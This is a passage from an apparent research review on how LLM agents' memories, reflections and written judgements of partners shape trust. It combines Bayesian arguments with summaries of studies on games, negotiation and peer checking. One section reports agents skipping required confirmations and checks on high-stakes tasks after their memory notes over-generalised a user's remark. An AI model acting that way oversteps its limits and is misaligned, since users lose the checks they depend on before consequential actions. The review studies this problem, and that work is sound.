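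ReasoningBank gives its agents only lessons, so raw records could not have distracted them. Removing the lessons made these agents less successful at web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even strings of symbols, hardly changed their success. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents often ignore what their lessons mean, partly because many lessons are too vague to guide an action.

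The two findings are compatible. Zhao and colleagues mostly measured whether agents completed long tasks, and a lesson can change some steps without changing the final result. Nakayashiki measured one choice between two tools, with a lesson about that same task. Zhao and colleagues also found evidence that lessons affected what an agent did. Of the shopping-site tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed without lessons but failed with them, about a third failed because the agent relied on wrong assumptions in the lessons. "Bob is untrustworthy" is as general as the lessons that agents ignored, but it bears directly on whether to deal with Bob.

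### Notes and transcripts

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) compared how agents act on a written conclusion with how they act on the events behind it. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. In a later session, the agent received either the transcript of that exchange or the note the model had written about it, and then faced a high-stakes task in which it should have asked the user or run a check.

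Without any memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the required check in less than 1% of cases. With transcripts, they did so in 10% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the task. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%. Notes did the most additional harm compared with transcripts when the task involved a single item. When the agent had to apply a batch of decisions, transcripts did as much harm as notes, and Sonnet acted without the check in about 83% of cases with either. Raw history can also change agents' behaviour without any notes. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that long histories erode agents' intention to cooperate.

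One of Sonnet's notes about the user reads "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". This turns a remark about one chore into a lasting trait, much as "Bob is untrustworthy" turns one event into a judgement of Bob's character. Liang and colleagues had a model rate 599 such notes, and it judged 93% of them broader than the original instruction. But the ratings didn't consistently predict which notes would lead to unsafe actions. No agent had both the note and the transcript, so the comparison doesn't show which one an agent would follow if they conflicted. The comparison also concerns what a user wants, not whether a partner is trustworthy.

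### Written beliefs about opponents

Some evidence suggests that writing a belief down gives it more influence in games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) had three open-weight models play against opponents with hidden strategies, cards or roles. In the repeated games, the prompt listed every past move. Linear probes, which are simple statistical tools, used the model's internal activity to estimate what it had inferred about its opponent. These estimates were usually more accurate than the model's answer when asked.

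The models nevertheless used their internal beliefs less than beliefs written into the prompt. By analogy, a model could register from the five days that Bob is mostly fair and still not act on it until it was written in the prompt. But written beliefs did not reliably increase the models' payoffs.

Agents can also disregard written judgements of partners. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate 20 deals in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. Between games, agents kept only a numerical judgement of each of the others, a trust score from 0 to 1. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which both usually learned to give the saboteur the lowest score.

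Agents were more likely to accept an offer that met their own minimum when it came from a party they trusted than from one they distrusted. The gap averaged between 9 and 40 points, depending on the model and scoring method. But most of the low-trust offers came from the saboteur, so the offers themselves may have been worse. Agents that saw the scores did not make significantly more deals unless they also received instructions on how to use them.

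In one set of games, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the same scores again with such instructions added, and the share of games that ended in a deal rose by 17 to 31 percentage points. The scores were identical, so their influence depended on the rest of the prompt. Gemini ignored or overrode its scores in at least 74% of the cases where its rejection blocked a deal. Neither model saw the transcripts of earlier games, so the study can't show whether they would have relied more on the transcripts than on the scores.

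### Reputation in a game of random sides

Ellawela's agents wrote their judgements of each other in words. They played Avalon, a game in which a loyal majority tries to complete missions and a few "evil" players secretly try to sabotage them. In the main series, five agents running on GPT-5.1 played 50 games, each with three loyal players and two evil ones. A leader proposed a team for each mission. The players were Alice, Bob (not the Bob who shares money), Charlie, Diana and Eve.

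The program revealed everyone's role at the end of each game, before the agents wrote their notes on each other's "playstyle or patterns". Ellawela measured reputation by counting positive words such as "trustworthy", "solid" and "safe" in what the agents had written by game 20. The counts were 76 for Alice, 63 for Diana, 42 for Bob and 29 for Eve. Over games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 for Bob and Eve. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela left out the places that leaders gave themselves.

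The program drew the sides at random for every game, so a player's past loyalty could not predict the present side:

$$P(\text{Alice is evil now} \mid \text{her past sides}) = P(\text{Alice is evil now}) = \tfrac{2}{5}$$

For an ordinary loyal player, two of the other four players are evil, so each has a one-in-two chance of being evil at the start of the game, whatever the notes contain. The preference for Alice was not necessarily an error, because a leader has to choose somebody for the first mission and reputation is a harmless way to break a tie. It would be an error if agents favoured a player with a good reputation despite suspicious conduct in the current game, but Ellawela did not test for that.

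Style could still be informative if players behaved differently on the two sides. Agents described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was evil. For Alice the counts were 28 and 1. If Alice speaks plainly only when loyal, then plain speech from her in the current game is evidence about her side. However, the agents chose these words after learning the roles, so they may have fitted the description to the role. Role assignments probably affected the reputation scores too, since a player who drew the loyal side more often in the first 20 games would have collected more praise. The scores would then partly reflect luck.

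The link between reputation and team places is a correlation across four players, and Ellawela did not swap the players' notes to see whether their team places would change. Alice and Diana may have drawn the loyal side more often in the later games and so given less cause for suspicion. Or a steady advantage, such as a more persuasive manner, may have won them both praise and team places.

In a separate comparison of games with five to ten players, evil won 40 of 60 games with notes from earlier games and 48 of 60 without notes. That difference could easily be chance, and in the five-player games evil won six out of ten either way. If the notes misled loyal players, the effect was too small to show up in these results.

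The agents sometimes objected to relying on the past. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn the evil side this time. Eve suggested avoiding the usual trusted pairs and sending Bob and Charlie instead. The agents could state the problem, but their advice may have been tactical, since a saboteur would also have reason to break up a trusted pair. The 46% figure covers games before and after this exchange, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings changed anyone's choices.

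### From tools to partners

Nakayashiki's experiment applies the fixed-events test to tools rather than partners, and Ellawela's involves partners but doesn't apply the test. Together they make it plausible, but don't establish, that a written judgement of a partner can change an agent's choice even when the agent can see the partner's whole record. They don't support the stronger claim that agents follow the judgement more than the events. Nakayashiki's readers still chose the better tool in 88% of cases when their prompts included the misleading lesson.

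Departures from the record are also harder to recognise with partners than with tools. The log made one tool clearly better, but in a repeated social dilemma a single defection can be a good reason to retaliate, so an agent that refuses Bob after day three may be following the record correctly. A direct test would give every agent the same five days and vary only the memory item, which could call Bob untrustworthy, restate that he kept the money on day three, or concern something unrelated. The difference in behaviour between agents given the first item and those given the second would be the effect of the judgement.

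## Why would a judgement survive evidence against it?

A mistaken judgement of Bob would do little lasting harm if the agent corrected it as his record improved. Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much the agent should revise it.

### What ten good rounds are worth

Suppose Bob's record is worse than before. In five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma he cooperates three times and defects twice, and the agent wants to estimate the probability θ that he cooperates in any one round. The agent starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before the first round it treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives this estimate after *c* cooperations and *d* defections:

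$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{c + 1}{c + d + 2}$$

After five rounds the estimate is 4/7, or 0.57. If Bob then cooperates ten times in a row, it rises to 14/17, or 0.82.

The formula assumes that Bob's probability of cooperating never changes and that his moves don't depend on the agent's. If he can reform, recent rounds should count for more and the estimate should rise even faster. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly trust recovers in practice, but if an agent's estimate is still well below 0.82 after those ten rounds, that needs some explanation.

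An agent's judgement of Bob could survive evidence against it in at least four ways. The agent may count his old defections again, interpret his new moves to fit the judgement, stop meeting him, or treat him so badly that he defects. Experiments have shown that language models can count evidence twice and settle on one partner too early, but those experiments did not study reflections about a partner's character. The case for biased interpretation and provoked defection rests on arguments from probability and game theory.

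### Counting the same defections again

The judgement "Bob is untrustworthy" came from his two defections, so it adds nothing to them, but a model that finds it unlabelled among the observations may count it as well. Suppose the agent reflects five times during Bob's ten good rounds, and each time treats the old judgement as two new defections. It now counts 13 cooperations and 12 defections:

$$\frac{13 + 1}{13 + 12 + 2} = \frac{14}{27} \approx 0.52$$

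The estimate has fallen from 0.57, although Bob has only cooperated since. Even if the agent stopped reflecting, Bob would need another 47 cooperations to raise the estimate to 0.82. If the agent kept reflecting after every second round, the estimate would approach 0.5 no matter how long he cooperated.

Some models count copies of the same evidence as separate evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was correct 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. When a source's three reports were copies, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of about 2.9 independent reports.

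Haiku also overweighted three agreeing reports that were independent, counting them as 3.9 reports, so not all of the excess was double counting. The weight it gave three reports should have fallen by two thirds when they were copies instead of independent, but it fell by only a quarter. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exact. In one condition, three partly dependent reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, and both models weighed them at 1.70. Unlike Haiku, these two models could reason before answering. All three had information about which reports shared a source, which an agent reading unlabelled reflections lacks.

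The wording of repeated evidence may also matter. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested models on documents about 1,635 controversial questions and found that a paraphrase of an argument could persuade them more than independent support. If the same is true of memory, five differently worded complaints about Bob would count against him more than five identical ones. LangChain's request for "novel" insights would then make the problem worse, because it encourages the model to reword earlier ones.

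Repeated records can also keep contrary evidence out of the prompt. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four memory systems an outdated claim for each of 190 questions. In one version, the system stored the claim once. In a second, it also retrieved the claim six times. In a third, it also wrote a new record derived from the claim after each retrieval. All versions then received the same verified correction.

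Retrieval alone hardly changed the old claim's share of the search results. Writing records derived from that claim raised its share sharply in all four systems, and those records then crowded out the correction. The share stayed high through 30 further searches with no new writing. In a shopping example, a user wanted low-carb frozen vegetables, but records derived from an earlier recommendation for keto bars redirected the agent's choice. Li and colleagues scripted the extra records, so the experiment shows how such records affect retrieval, not how often agents would write them. A reflection step routinely writes such records, so five reflections about Bob's character could fill five places in the search results that records of his good rounds might have taken.

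### Reflections that copy each other

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, searched old logs of Reflexion agents, which reread their own critiques before each new attempt at a task, for critiques that had stopped changing. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The measure was a repetition rate:

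$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}$$

A near copy is a reflection whose text has a similarity of at least 0.85 to an earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 50 tasks on which the agent reflected, 16 had a near-copy rate of 0.5 or more. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the correct object, although every attempt began with a correct description of the task. When the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

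The stuck tasks took 7.6 attempts on average and the others 1.5. The reflections may not explain the difference, since a hard task also gives the agent more chances to repeat itself. To check, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one each. The agents did not solve the other 14 within the limit of ten attempts.

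Those 14 failures are hard to interpret because the paper's text conflicts with one of its tables. According to the text, agents with ordinary reflections solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but the table lists solutions within ten attempts for 12 of them. If the table is right, agents solved ten tasks with their faulty reflections that they failed without them, so the memory helped more often than it hurt.

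To fix this, Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that extracts failed and repeated actions from the log and adds them to the reflection prompt, so that the model doesn't have to infer what went wrong. The share of reflections naming the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, and the agents solved three of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also restated the task and asked for exact objects, which makes the 86% weaker evidence that the extracted actions helped. GPT-4o mini named the correct object every time without this help, but solved only two tasks.

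All of this concerns tasks rather than partners. An equivalent remedy for Bob would be to include a count of his moves in the reflection prompt. However, these agents kept writing about the tomato even though they could check the household task against its description, and there is no such description of Bob's character.

### Reading new moves to fit the judgement

An agent may count each round once and still learn nothing from it, depending on what it thinks Bob's cooperation means. Suppose a reliable partner cooperates 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. Each cooperation multiplies the odds that Bob is reliable rather than careless by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so ten in a row multiply them by about 357.

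Now suppose the stored judgement describes Bob as manipulative, and a manipulative partner also cooperates 90% of the time while waiting for a chance to profit from betrayal. The ratio becomes 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the ten cooperations don't change the judgement. This can be rational, because some partners do build trust to exploit it. But two defections are rarely enough to tell whether a partner is careless or manipulative, so the model's choice of adjective could determine whether Bob can redeem himself.

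A simpler error can occur when behaviour is ambiguous. If Bob pays his share late in each of ten rounds, and good and bad partners are equally likely to do so, the agent's estimate should stay at 4/7. But if the agent counts every late payment as a defection because it already considers Bob untrustworthy, it is using its judgement as evidence for that same judgement, and the estimate falls to 4/17, or 0.24. If a model also writes the observations, it might record "Bob tried to cheat me again", and even rereading the whole memory stream later wouldn't correct the mistake.

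### The martingale test

Biased interpretation is hard to prove in a single case, because an agent that distrusts Bob more after a late payment might be right. Over many cases it should leave a statistical trace. A rational agent can expect to change its mind but cannot predict in which direction, since if it knew that it would think better of Bob tomorrow, it should think better of him now. Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale:

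$$E[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

Here *b* is the present belief and Δ*b* the next revision. The benchmark has the property. At an estimate of 4/7, the agent expects Bob to cooperate with probability 4/7, which would raise the estimate to 5/8, and to defect with probability 3/7, which would lower it to 4/8. The average of the possible new estimates is the old one:

$$\frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{5}{8} + \frac{3}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{8} = \frac{4}{7}$$

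An agent that double counts fails the test because it could predict that its next reflection will lower the estimate from 4/7 to 4/9 even if Bob does nothing.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test of language models. They fitted a straight line to many pairs of beliefs and revisions:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The score is the slope β₁. A positive slope means that the higher a belief starts, the more the model tends to revise it upwards. He and colleagues call this entrenchment, a systematic tendency to revise beliefs towards what one already believes, whatever the evidence. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, opinions posted on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each stage from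 0 to 1.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. At a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts half a point higher receives a revision 0.05 higher at each step of reasoning, and these differences can add up. Instructions to think critically barely changed the average slope. Slopes further from zero went with less accurate forecasts. Results were less consistent when two copies of a model debated each other.

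He and colleagues tested how models from 2024 and 2025 reasoned, not how they responded to new evidence from outside. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that response and found the opposite. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched a large set of combinations for the best protein, reaction or material. They chose a small batch of experiments, saw the results and chose again, usually for ten rounds. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed that each ingredient belonged in the best combination.

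The slopes were negative, which means all five models over-reacted to new results, whether the prompt contained the full chemistry or disguised the ingredients as cars, trees and animals. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models were not entrenched in their prior beliefs.

They also found a flaw in the original test. If the judging model rates a belief too high, its next rating will probably be lower, so the belief appears to fall. These random errors produce a negative slope even for a rational agent. In a simulation of such an agent, the uncorrected slope was −0.035. A corrected version of the test, which uses the belief from one step earlier to cancel the error, gave a slope of 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The over-reaction in the biochemical experiments remained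 after the correction. Since these errors lower the slope, they can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and may have made entrenchment look weaker than it was.

Akke and colleagues suggest that the difference in evidence could reconcile the two studies. Models that only think further about a question drift towards their first answer, while models that receive new data rely on it too heavily. An agent that remembers Bob is closer to the first case when it reflects on old notes and to the second when it sees his latest move. Neither study involved reflections or partners, so this is a guess about where entrenchment would appear. Overreacting to new data would help Bob after a good round, but it would also make a single defection look worse than it is.

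### Partners the agent stops meeting

Later cooperation can change an agent's estimate of how often a partner cooperates only if the agent keeps dealing with that partner. Suppose the agent drops any partner whose estimate falls below 0.4. One defection at the first meeting gives an estimate of 1/3, so the agent never deals with that partner again and the estimate never changes. A partner who really cooperates 80% of the time has a 20% chance of being dropped this way. A partner who cooperates at the first meeting is very unlikely to be dropped later, since later runs of defections raise the total risk only to about 21%.

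Mistakes in a partner's favour don't last in the same way. If someone who cooperates only 20% of the time cooperates at the first meeting, the agent estimates their chance of cooperating at 2/3. It therefore keeps dealing with them, and the later meetings soon correct the estimate.

Jerker Denrell argued in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) that people's bad first impressions of each other last longer than good ones because they reduce further contact, and that they are more likely to change when circumstances keep bringing two people together. By the same reasoning, an agent that has to work with another agent every day should correct a mistaken judgement of it sooner than one that can choose a different partner.

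A bad impression can last even if contact continues. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that the bias remains if the agent merely gathers less evidence about options it thinks are poor. In the paper's main example, a learner draws two payoffs from a distribution whose true average is zero, then ten more if the first two look good but only one more if they look bad. If the first two average +1, the later draws bring the overall average down to 1/6 on average, but if they average −1, the single later draw raises it only to −2/3 on average. For payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero.

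A learner that uses Bayes' rule allows for the size of the sample, and its beliefs are correct on average. Even so, Denrell proves for normally distributed payoffs that most such learners end up with a belief below the average they started from. The agent that drops partners it rates below 0.4 is rational in this Bayesian sense. If partners' true rates of cooperation are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its estimate of 1/3 for those who defect at the first meeting is correct on average, but too low for the good partners among them. Avoidance therefore passes the martingale test, so an agent can lose good partners permanently without any entrenchment.

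Du calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of reflective memory. In Du's example, an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to a program always fails will never make that call again, so it never collects the evidence that would overturn the belief. The longer the agent runs, the more decisions the mistake affects.

Agents do commit too early, at least when they judge competence. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model send each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had asked each peer, how often each had been right, and a reminder that it might have tested one of them too little.

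Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within a few rounds and stay with it. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to less-tested options did much better. In a further test where the peers had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen was mainly asking the worse peer at the end of half its runs, which is no better than chance. Giving it the algorithm's formula reduced this to 23%, and giving it the calculated scores reduced it to zero.

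These results fit Denrell's argument but don't all follow from it. Qwen often stayed with peer A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%. Early failures should have made it switch to B, so a preference for the peer listed first may explain this better. The agents also saw exact tallies instead of reflections. An agent with only "B is unreliable" in its prompt would not know that it had tested B only once.

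In the biochemical experiments, too, the models kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tried, although they mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to explore made no difference. Agents with a statistical tool explored more once Akke and colleagues removed the past results from their prompts. Together with over-reaction, this suggests that a grudge could form when one early defection moves an agent's belief too far and the agent then stays with the partners it already knows.

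### Distrust that brings about defection

Bob may also respond to the way the agent treats him. Suppose that from the sixth round he plays tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move, and that the agent cooperated in round five. If the agent keeps cooperating for ten rounds, so does Bob, and the estimate reaches 14/17 as before. If the agent expects the worst and defects in all ten, Bob cooperates in round six and defects in the next nine. The record now contains four cooperations and 11 defections:

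$$\frac{4 + 1}{4 + 11 + 2} = \frac{5}{17} \approx 0.29$$

The agent's estimate of Bob is 0.82 or 0.29 depending on how the agent itself acts, even though Bob is the same in both cases. With the payoffs used earlier, the distrustful agent collects 14 points over those ten rounds instead of 30. Avoidance leaves the agent without new evidence, whereas this kind of distrust produces accurate records that seem to confirm the judgement.

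A cautious attempt to make peace could also fail. If the agent cooperates in round 16, Bob copies its defection from round 15 and the agent scores nothing. Bob then cooperates in round 17, but if the agent has gone back to defecting, Bob defects again in round 18. To restore mutual cooperation, the agent has to cooperate again in round 17, right after Bob's apparent betrayal.

The agent wrongly treats Bob's moves as evidence of a fixed trait. Over the ten rounds, Bob cooperated in the only round that followed a cooperative move by the agent, and in none of the nine that followed a defection. A raw history of both players' moves contains that pattern, but the judgement "Bob is untrustworthy" leaves out the agent's own moves.

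How far this argument applies depends on the partner. A partner who always cooperates would keep supplying evidence against the judgement, though the agent would have to pay attention to it. But if the partner plays GRIM, it would never cooperate again after the agent's first defection, and the agent would be right to expect defection from then on.

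## How long does distrust last once a partner behaves well again?

When a partner responds to distrust, as Bob does when he plays tit for tat, it is hard to tell which side is prolonging the conflict. A scripted partner avoids this problem because it behaves the same however the agents treat it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tracks how six models lost and regained trust in a scripted partner over a series of games. The agents carried a running summary from one game to the next, so the results concern summaries, not reflections or raw history.

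### A coin for every check

In Chen's game, four agents, A to D, escape from a room if one of them gives the correct four-part password. Each agent knows the answer to one simple arithmetic puzzle, which supplies one part. It can see who has endorsed an answer to each of the other three puzzles, but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it itself, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins as their score. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random.

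A, B and C run on the model under test. D follows a script that sets which games it answers wrongly. D always holds the fourth puzzle, so an agent that pays to see that puzzle is checking D. The other agents aren't told when D is wrong and have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer.

Chen counted the checks in each game and the share aimed at D. The baseline was the same model with no memory of earlier games. Without this baseline, a naturally cautious model would look distrustful. The table leaves out games in which D was wrong.

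| Model | Checks per game: no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only | D's share: no memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 0% | 28% |
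| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 24% | 22% |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it by less, and the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance.

After D failed once, in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 gave it only part of this reduction in checks over the next ten games, and Gemini Pro gave it none. Chen says Sonnet also checked D more after a failure, but its average was almost the same as with a reliable D. The comparison may hide a small effect, because the average for a reliable D includes the opening game, when the agents had no record to go on, while the average after a failure excludes it. If the reliable series also lasted 11 games and Sonnet made its usual 5.3 checks in the first, it averaged about 1.9 in the others, slightly fewer than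 the 2.19 it averaged after a failure.

Distrust also returned after trust had formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks and Sonnet 2.87, both well above their levels with a reliable D.

### Suspicion of innocent teammates

After the early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro aimed a much larger share of their checks at D than their versions without memory did. Opus and Sonnet did not. Chen describes them as re-checking the whole team and compares this to "collective punishment".

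The shares are a poor guide to how often the innocent agents were checked, because the total number of checks changed too. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives a rough count of the checks on A, B and C. With Gemini Pro, that count rose from about 0.6 per game when D was reliable to 2.0 after D's one failure, the largest rise of any model. With Opus it rose from 1.2 to 1.6, and with Sonnet it did not rise. So Gemini Pro singled out D, but most of its extra checks were on agents that had done nothing wrong.

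Checking an innocent teammate may have been fair. When a volunteer died, the survivors knew only that at least one of the four parts was wrong, so they had reason to check everyone. Another weakness of the shares is that D's share could rise simply because games lasted longer, since agents normally checked the first two puzzles before they reached D's puzzle in the second or third round.

### Is slow recovery a grudge?

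Chen found that a partner with a clean record earned its discount within a few games, while one that began with a failure earned it only gradually. Chen compares this to people's tendency to weigh bad impressions more heavily than good ones. But the costs in this game could produce the same pattern without that tendency.

Suppose a volunteer with four coins is sure of every part of the password except D's, which is wrong with probability *p*. If it uses D's answer unchecked, it expects to finish with 4(1 − *p*) coins. If it pays for a check, it finishes with 3. Checking is worthwhile when

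$$4(1 - p) < 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

With the uniform prior used for Bob, *p* falls to 1/4 after two correct games if D has never failed, after five if it has failed once, and after eight if it has failed twice. A more optimistic prior lowers all three numbers, but D still needs more correct games the more often it has failed. A careful agent should therefore take longer to trust D again after a failure than to trust it in the first place.

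By this standard, 11 games are too few to reveal a grudge. When D failed in the first two games, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at D in games 9 to 11. By then D had been right six to eight times in a row, about when an agent with this prior would stop checking. The experiment shows that suspicion can last for at least six good games, but not whether it would have ended soon after.

Checking for too long harms agents. In series where D failed at least once, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for those running on GPT-5.1. Random elimination after nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of the Flash agents' deaths.

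### Two failures together and two apart

In one comparison, Chen keeps the number of failures at two and changes only their timing. The table gives the results for the two Claude models, again counting only games in which D was right.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: D's share | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.11 | 0.246 | 2.19 | 0.247 |
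| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 0.527 | 2.13 | 0.573 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 0.594 | 2.15 | 0.448 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 0.274 | 2.87 | 0.388 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 0.368 | 2.11 | 0.237 |

The agents directed far more of their checks at D after two failures in a row than after the same two failures spread apart. An agent that only counted failures would end with the same estimate of D in both cases, and the last failure was more recent when they were spread apart. Chen suggests that the agents carry trust as a "compressed narrative", in which two adjacent failures combine into "D is unreliable" but two scattered ones rarely do. If so, summarising events could lead an agent to judge D unreliable because its failures happened to fall close together.

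However, the Claude models did almost the same amount of checking in both cases. Adjacent failures changed only where the models checked, so Chen's conclusion that such failures "sustain suspicion far longer" depends on the shares alone.

The experiment also has no condition in which agents read the raw logs instead of a summary. Those agents might have reacted to the timing in the same way, which would mean that compression is not the cause.

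First impressions could also explain the difference. The adjacent failures came before D had done anything right, whereas the spread failures had three good games between them. The series with failures in games 4 and 5 helps to distinguish the two explanations, because those failures were adjacent but not early. In that series, Sonnet's share of 0.388 is higher than its share for spread failures, as Chen's reading predicts, but Opus's share of 0.274 is lower than its own share for spread failures.

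Opus's average includes three games played before D had failed, which lowers it. In games 9 to 11, the share of its checks aimed at D was 0.39, still only slightly above its average of 0.368 for spread failures and well below the 0.55 it reached after failures in the first two games. Opus therefore fits the first-impressions account better. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro don't fit it, because in those last three games they aimed more of their checks at D after the mid-run failures (0.92 and 0.43) than after the early ones (0.82 and 0.21).

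Two failures in a row might also reasonably suggest that D has a temporary problem, such as a technical fault. That would justify watching D closely at first and relaxing as the good games accumulated. Opus's share in the last three games was no lower than its average over all nine good games, so a temporary problem explains Opus's initial wariness better than it explains why that wariness lasted.

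A simpler possibility is that the agents noticed the adjacent failures more often. The schedule fixed how often D failed, but it didn't control how often the others found out. In the first two games they had little reason to trust anyone, so they probably checked enough to trace a conflict to D's puzzle. By game 5 they may have been checking less, and would then have learned less from a volunteer's death about who was to blame.

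If Chen's reading is right, a third adjacent failure should have made the story about D firmer. Opus's share did rise, to 0.594, but Sonnet's fell to 0.448. With only ten series for each schedule, that fall may be noise, and so may parts of the pattern Chen is trying to explain. The timing of failures seems to matter, but the evidence doesn't show that summarising them is the reason.

### When a profile replaces the record

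In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) give somewhat better evidence that compression matters. They had a model answer a question after seeing several peers' answers to it, along with each peer's answers to five earlier questions. To test whether the model used this record, they had the peer that had always been right answer the current question wrongly, while one that had been wrong answered it correctly. A model that relied on the record would follow the peer that was now wrong.

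Two small models with the raw history in their prompts mostly did not keep distrusting a peer that had become reliable. Zhou and colleagues had trained both models to answer correctly alongside one reliable and one unreliable peer, then swapped the peers' roles. When Qwen 2.5 3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy after the swap fell from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming problems. It apparently judged the peers' current arguments and made little use of who had been right before. The history did not mark earlier answers as right or wrong, so a small model may also have struggled to work out whom to trust.

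The researchers then had the model read only the history and write a profile of the peers' reliability, then answer the new question using the profile instead of the history. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash answered 96.7% of 90 general-knowledge questions correctly when the peers behaved as before, but only 46.7% after the swap. It scored 85.6% with no peers, so trusting the written profile led it to miss many questions it could have answered correctly alone. GPT-5 mini's score fell much less, from 85.6% to 81.1%.

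A written profile can thus lead an agent to rely heavily on a peer's past conduct even when it no longer predicts the peer's present behavior. But Zhou and colleagues did not test Gemini on the swap with the raw history, so the size of the profile's own effect is unknown. The results also don't measure recovery, because the peers changed for only one question and no agent could have predicted the change from their earlier answers.

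Distrust can also persist when an agent's history is not summarised. In a three-player game in *The Memory Curse*, two agents could recall 80 rounds of play and the third could recall two. Only the agent with the short memory kept trying to cooperate. A partner's old defections may therefore keep affecting an agent's judgement either because a summary has recorded them as a trait or because the agent can still see them in the full record.

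### Reacting to a record and acting well on it

An agent may correctly revise its opinion of a partner and still take the wrong precautions. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) separated the opinion from the precautions using 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on, check, help or replace an imperfect partner. The rules and costs were explicit, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. Each model's prompt contained the full history, with no reflections or summaries.

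GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56% to 82%. Yet most of them responded to evidence in the right direction. Across 36 pairs of histories, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice when it should have, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31 pairs.

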